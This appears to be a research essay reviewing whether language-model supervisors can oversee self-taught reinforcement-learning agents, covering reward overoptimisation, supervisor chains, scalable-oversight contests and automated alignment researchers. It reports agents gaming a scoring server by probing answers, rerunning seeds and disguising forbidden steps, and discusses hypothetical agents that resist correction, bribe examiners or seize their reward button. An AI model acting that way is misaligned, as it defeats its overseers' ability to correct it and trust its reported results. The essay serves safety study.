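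A more direct test would be to train one language model with very long reinforcement learning on tasks such as controlling simulated factories, and repeat the insecure-code experiment on copies saved during training. If narrow training still changed the late copies as broadly as the early ones, the inherited characters would probably still be shaping how the model generalises. If the effect faded while the model kept learning, its behaviour would increasingly depend on something else, and good behaviour in cases that can be checked would be weaker evidence of good behaviour in other cases.

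## Whether an automated supervisor can steer a self-taught system

A self-taught system that runs a factory might take a million actions a day, far more than any team of people could review. Even if people could judge each action correctly, something faster would have to do most of the judging. A language model is the obvious candidate for this *automated supervisor*, because its training text at least discusses consent and honesty. The fifth premise of the hope is that such a model can judge actions in place of people, and that stronger models can replace it in turn, without errors growing.

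The arrangement is a loop:

1. The student acts, and the supervisor scores a sample of what it does.
2. Developers use these scores to train a reward model, which is cheap enough to run on every action.
3. The student learns by trial and error to raise the reward model's score.
4. If the student passes its tests, it becomes the supervisor of the next, stronger student.

Errors can enter at every step. The supervisor may misjudge a recording of pumps and valves that it can only partly interpret, the reward model may reproduce the supervisor's judgements inaccurately, and the student may find actions that both rate too highly. The student then teaches its remaining errors to the next student.

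### Rewards that users can correct

Silver and Sutton's proposal covers the first three steps. A network computes the reward from measured signals, such as heart rate and hours of sleep. In the simplest case it would be a weighted sum:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here each s is a signal and each w is its weight. The agent learns to raise r, while a second learning process adjusts the weights to make the user more satisfied. If a fitness agent keeps its user on a treadmill until two in the morning and she complains, the weight on steps should fall and the weight on sleep should rise.

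Silver and Sutton count an adaptable reward as a safety benefit. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth to make them. Silver and Sutton argue that signs of human concern would change the reward before production got that far, much as people change the goals they set for each other when they see someone gaming those goals. They admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents work alone for long periods.

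Byrnes (2025) argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the plan would fail with a sufficiently capable agent. An agent rewarded for its user's steps could force her to exercise, or take her step counter and attach it to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for her Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If her satisfaction is part of the reward, the agent could force her to report that she is satisfied.

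He thinks adjusting the weights doesn't help if every possible setting rewards something dangerous. He calls a hypothetical system that chooses among combinations of 100 signals "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He acknowledges that Silver and Sutton describe their design only vaguely and that he may have misread it.

Byrnes also doubts that people could go on correcting the reward. Developers now train an agent, see what it does wrong, switch it off and change something. He expects this to work well for years and then fail, because an agent that plans well enough will treat correction as an obstacle and could behave perfectly until it can no longer be corrected.

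An agent also may not want the reward its developers chose. Byrnes compares this to an alcoholic who takes disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. His brain would still reward him for drinking, but he has come to value sobriety, so he changes what his brain will reward. That is admirable in a person, but a programmer would not want an agent to rewrite its reward in the same way.

Sutton, who replied to Byrnes on X, is generally more relaxed. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a talk in which he attributed public fear of AI partly to politics and recommended "decentralized cooperation" over a common purpose. According to *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver thinks simulations will help as a safeguard because developers can watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. This would expose an openly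 cruel agent, but it would be much less useful against the kind Byrnes worries about, which behaves well as long as people can still correct it.

Using a language model as the judge would address part of Byrnes's objection. No combination of heart rate and step counts can express whether the user agreed to the exercise, but a reward function could query a language model about it. However, *Foom & Doom 2* argues that using AI systems to help supervise others is unlikely to help with the brain-like systems Byrnes expects, and he thinks a learning process inside the reward function would only change how the system games the reward. He may be too pessimistic about a judge that has the right concept, but that concept must also hold up when the student searches for its weak points.

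### How far a student can push a score

Suppose a school hires teachers by how well they interview. Choosing the best of five candidates will probably improve the teaching, because people who explain themselves clearly in an interview often do so in class. Choosing the best of 10,000 may get the school someone who is good at interviews and nothing else, because selecting harder on the same interview favours such people more, an effect called *overoptimisation*.

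Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Comparing thousands of answers by hand would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the human judge and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised answers against those smaller models, and checked how the large model's scores changed.

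One of their methods, *best-of-n*, generates n answers and keeps the one the small reward model scores highest. The true score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b · d)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. The constant a sets how quickly quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly the reward model's mistakes take over. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true score rises to 2.5 at d = 5. It is back to zero at d = 10, where all the optimisation has achieved nothing, and beyond that the answers are worse than the ones the model started with. The small reward model's own score, meanwhile, goes on rising.

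For best-of-n, d is approximately the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives d ≈ 2.4, well before the peak in this example. Reaching the peak would take about 200 billion answers, so with these values best-of-n would be harmless in practice. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from where it started. Gao and colleagues found that it also leads to overoptimisation, along a slightly different curve.

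Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, allowed more optimisation before the true score fell. Larger students gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more, within the range of sizes tested. That is mildly encouraging for weak supervision. But the curve shows an average over ordinary requests, and a small average loss could still include a few terrible actions.

More recent work suggests that using several different measures helps. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that training methods chosen to raise the score on a single safety test did not generalise, while methods chosen to raise three to five scores at once did better on a test not used in the search. For the jailbreak score, for instance, a model had to refuse harmful requests disguised in three different ways, so learning to spot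 one disguise was not enough.

Developers of language models also limit overoptimisation by penalising the student for moving too far from the original model. This makes sense when the original model writes much like a person. A self-taught agent starts from whatever behaviour its earlier rewards produced, so the same penalty could hold it close to a bad starting point. The agent is more likely to do things unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores are least reliable. Developers can collect new scores as the student changes, but this works only if the supervisor recognises the mistakes the reward model missed.

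### Chains of supervisors

The effect of repeated handovers depends on how much of the gap each student recovers. If a supervisor scores S, the strong ceiling is C and the performance gap recovered is PGR, the student scores

S + PGR × (C − S)

and then becomes the supervisor of the next one. The table follows some invented chains that start with a supervisor who is right 60 per cent of the time.

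| PGR at each step | First student (ceiling 70%) | Second student (ceiling 80%) | Third student (ceiling 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 68% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 68% | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 61% | 62.9% | 65.6% |

With a constant PGR of 0.8, the students nearly keep up with their ceilings. Each student falls short of its ceiling by a fifth of the gap between its supervisor's performance and that ceiling. If ceilings kept rising by 10 points a step, the shortfall would settle at 2.5 points. When the PGR declines, the shortfall grows from 2 points to 4.8 and then 8.9. All three students still outperform their supervisors, so a developer who checked only for improvement would miss the growing shortfall.

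The last row is the most relevant to rewards, because it uses the PGR that Burns and colleagues usually found in reward modelling. At that PGR, the third student is right less than two thirds of the time on a task where it could reach 90 per cent. Intermediate models helped in chess but not in reward modelling.

Accuracy alone also doesn't show which errors remain. Suppose half of the first supervisor's mistakes are careless slips and the other half come from missing every slow-acting harm. The students may correct the slips but still miss the harms, as students in earlier experiments filtered out random errors but kept systematic ones. The chain's overall accuracy would then rise without any improvement on slow-acting harms. Nobody could calculate the table for a real superhuman system, because both the students' scores and the ceilings require knowing the correct answers.

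Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent trying to get past it. They give both sides Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and measure how a model's rating depends on its general ability. The contests included debate, finding backdoors hidden in computer code, war games and Mafia, a party game in which some players conceal their roles. Overseers did much better in debate than in the other three, and their chances fell as the opponent's lead grew.

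They also studied chains in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. More steps make each contest easier, but the overseer has to win all of them. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trade-off. If the opponent leads by g rating points in general ability, and overseeing is easier than escaping by an amount worth h points, the overseer wins with probability

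P = 1 / (1 + 10^((g − h)/400))

Let h be 200 and the total gap 400. Covering the gap in one step succeeds 24 per cent of the time. With two steps of 200 points, the overseer has a 50 per cent chance at each, so the chain succeeds 25 per cent of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 64 per cent of the time, but the chain succeeds only 17 per cent of the time. Adding intermediate models therefore stops helping quite soon unless each handover is very reliable. The calculation assumes that a failure at one step is final and independent of the others, so it underestimates the chain's success if later supervisors can catch earlier mistakes and overestimates it if they all share the same blind spot.

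### Automated researchers

An automated supervisor could also invent better ways of supervising its successors. The plan that Burns and colleagues adopt depends on an AI system that can do this, and two studies from 2026 tested early versions of such a system.

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 work on the weak-to-strong problem (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The weak supervisor was a Qwen chat model with half a billion weights, and the strong student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The Qwen models' task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. The agents could propose methods, train models, read each other's findings and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

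Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. They did best when each started with a different vague direction. Without one, they soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human result.

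One method, with a PGR of 0.93, builds on contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth-like direction in the student's internal activity without using labels. The weak labels help decide which end of that direction means "better", and the method favours training examples where the direction and the weak label agree. It then tries small random changes to the student's weights and moves the weights towards changes that make its answers confident, and consistent when the two responses are swapped. Most of the information therefore comes from the student rather than its supervisor, as the idea of elicitation would suggest.

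The methods transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. They suspect their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude, and they tried only one idea.

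The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct answers from the server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the PGR went up. Others trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting points and kept whichever scored highest by chance. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and after they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

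Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but the agents could still submit as often as they liked, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in effect made the test part of the search. The figure of 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, and the results on mathematics and coding are better evidence. Ordinary checks have limits there too, because some methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the competition mathematics problems and harder coding problems that were meant to differ from the training questions.

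In their August study, Chen and colleagues moved from weak labels to ten kinds of misconduct, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train each kind out of small language models. For each test, the researchers measured the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. An agent couldn't do well by neglecting one test, because fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of only 0.43.

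The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for flattery) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking) of the distance. In all ten cases they also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When 28 experienced researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, the agents' best method beat theirs on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

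A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, as cheating. In most of these cases, agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but some agents copied the format of a test into their training data or disguised a forbidden step in their proposals. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

One trial came closer to the chain the fifth premise describes. Claude Sonnet 5 supervised the training of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72 per cent. The result is impressive for so little data, but the two models were only 2 points apart on a general capability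 index (156 and 158), and the early version had already had some training on good conduct. It was also a language model, so it already had the concepts the examples referred to.

### When nobody can grade the result

Both studies chose problems whose results a computer could grade. The weak-to-strong agents never saw the correct labels, but the server needed them to calculate PGR. In the August study, other models or fixed rules judged conduct that people had already learned to recognise. Without these scores, the agents could not have told which of their hundreds of ideas worked.

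In a discussion under his post, Byrnes similarly distinguishes results that people can easily verify from those they can't. Suppose a person controls an AI's reward button and presses it only after the AI has earned a billion dollars and the accounts have passed a careful inspection. He thinks this would work until the AI could seize the button, because money in a bank is easy to verify. If the person asked for a solution to the alignment problem instead, the AI would learn to produce whatever convinced them. Experts have disagreed about alignment for years, so some of them must already find wrong arguments convincing.

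A commenter replied that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one, which is true of many mathematical proofs. But an alignment method for a self-taught system has to work in situations that have not yet happened, and the most important check may be possible only when it is too late to change anything. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a system that keeps learning from experience would undergo. They also expect some failures to appear only after days of independent work, so each experiment would take far longer than the 30 minutes of training in their study.

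Wen, Qiu and colleagues hope that progress on graded problems can help with problems that have no simple score. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train models to judge such work. This remains a hope for now because transfer from chat to coding was uneven, though the agents took only five days to get this far.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

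Supervisors may also pass on traits that nobody notices in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write strings of numbers. They removed anything that broke the required format and trained a second model on the rest. The second model developed the same preference, although its training data contained only numbers. Misalignment could spread in the same way, even when the researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations.

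The effect appeared mainly when both models came from the same base. The reason is easiest to see when the changes are small. Let both models start with weights θ, and let the teacher's training add a change δ to them. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about Jδ, where J records how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce its squared error in copying the teacher, its own change is η · JᵀJδ, where η is the size of the step. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

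δ · (η · JᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the input is about. As the student learns to imitate the numbers, its weights move towards the teacher's overall, and this movement may include the change that produced the preference for owls. If the student has a different base model, its outputs depend on its weights in a different way, and the argument no longer applies.

A language model supervising a self-taught system would share no base with it, so hidden traits probably wouldn't pass between them in this way. This would help protect the student from a supervisor's concealed flaws. But the student also wouldn't acquire the supervisor's decency by accident, so everything it should learn from the supervisor would have to come through the content of the labels and rewards. The supervisor's visible mistakes would still pass to the student, since learning from a wrong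 label doesn't require a shared base.

The protection may disappear later in the chain. If the self-taught system supervised improved versions of itself that started from the same weights, teacher and student would share a base again. A flaw that developers had missed in the first system could then spread through data that looked harmless. Rewards carry much less information than the text in these experiments, so the risk is probably greatest where a student directly imitates its predecessor's outputs. Developers could reduce this risk by using supervisors from a different base, but those supervisors would be more likely to have different concepts from the student.

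### What the plan takes for granted

Burns and colleagues assume that the starting model has concepts such as honesty and no long-term goals of its own. Both assumptions are doubtful for a self-taught system, because its concepts may differ from ours and reward has shaped its behaviour from the beginning.

Their plan also assumes that people can align a superhuman researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical questions, such as what people value and how to combine their values when they disagree. Readers of the paper objected on a forum that the researcher would then probably have to settle these questions itself. Learning to do so from people who don't know the answers would be an extremely difficult case of weak-to-strong generalisation. It isn't clear how anyone would tell whether it had worked, because there are no correct labels from which to calculate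 a strong ceiling, as there were in the experiments.

One reply is that people could use the researcher only for goals that hardly anyone disputes, such as longer and healthier lives. This defends the first link in the chain fairly well, because a system can avoid poisoning a city without a theory of how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and it can leave the hard choices to people.

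The later links are harder to defend, because an automated researcher that trains its successor has to decide which behaviour to reward. Suppose the successor will run hospitals, and a poor man offers to sell a kidney to pay his debts. Some people would say his consent is enough, and others that his poverty makes it meaningless. The researcher could refer the case to people, but it would also have to recognise every other case that needs referring, including those in which nobody has yet noticed a moral question. According to Reed's (2026) summary of his interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work but that compelling evidence is missing for the step beyond human level.
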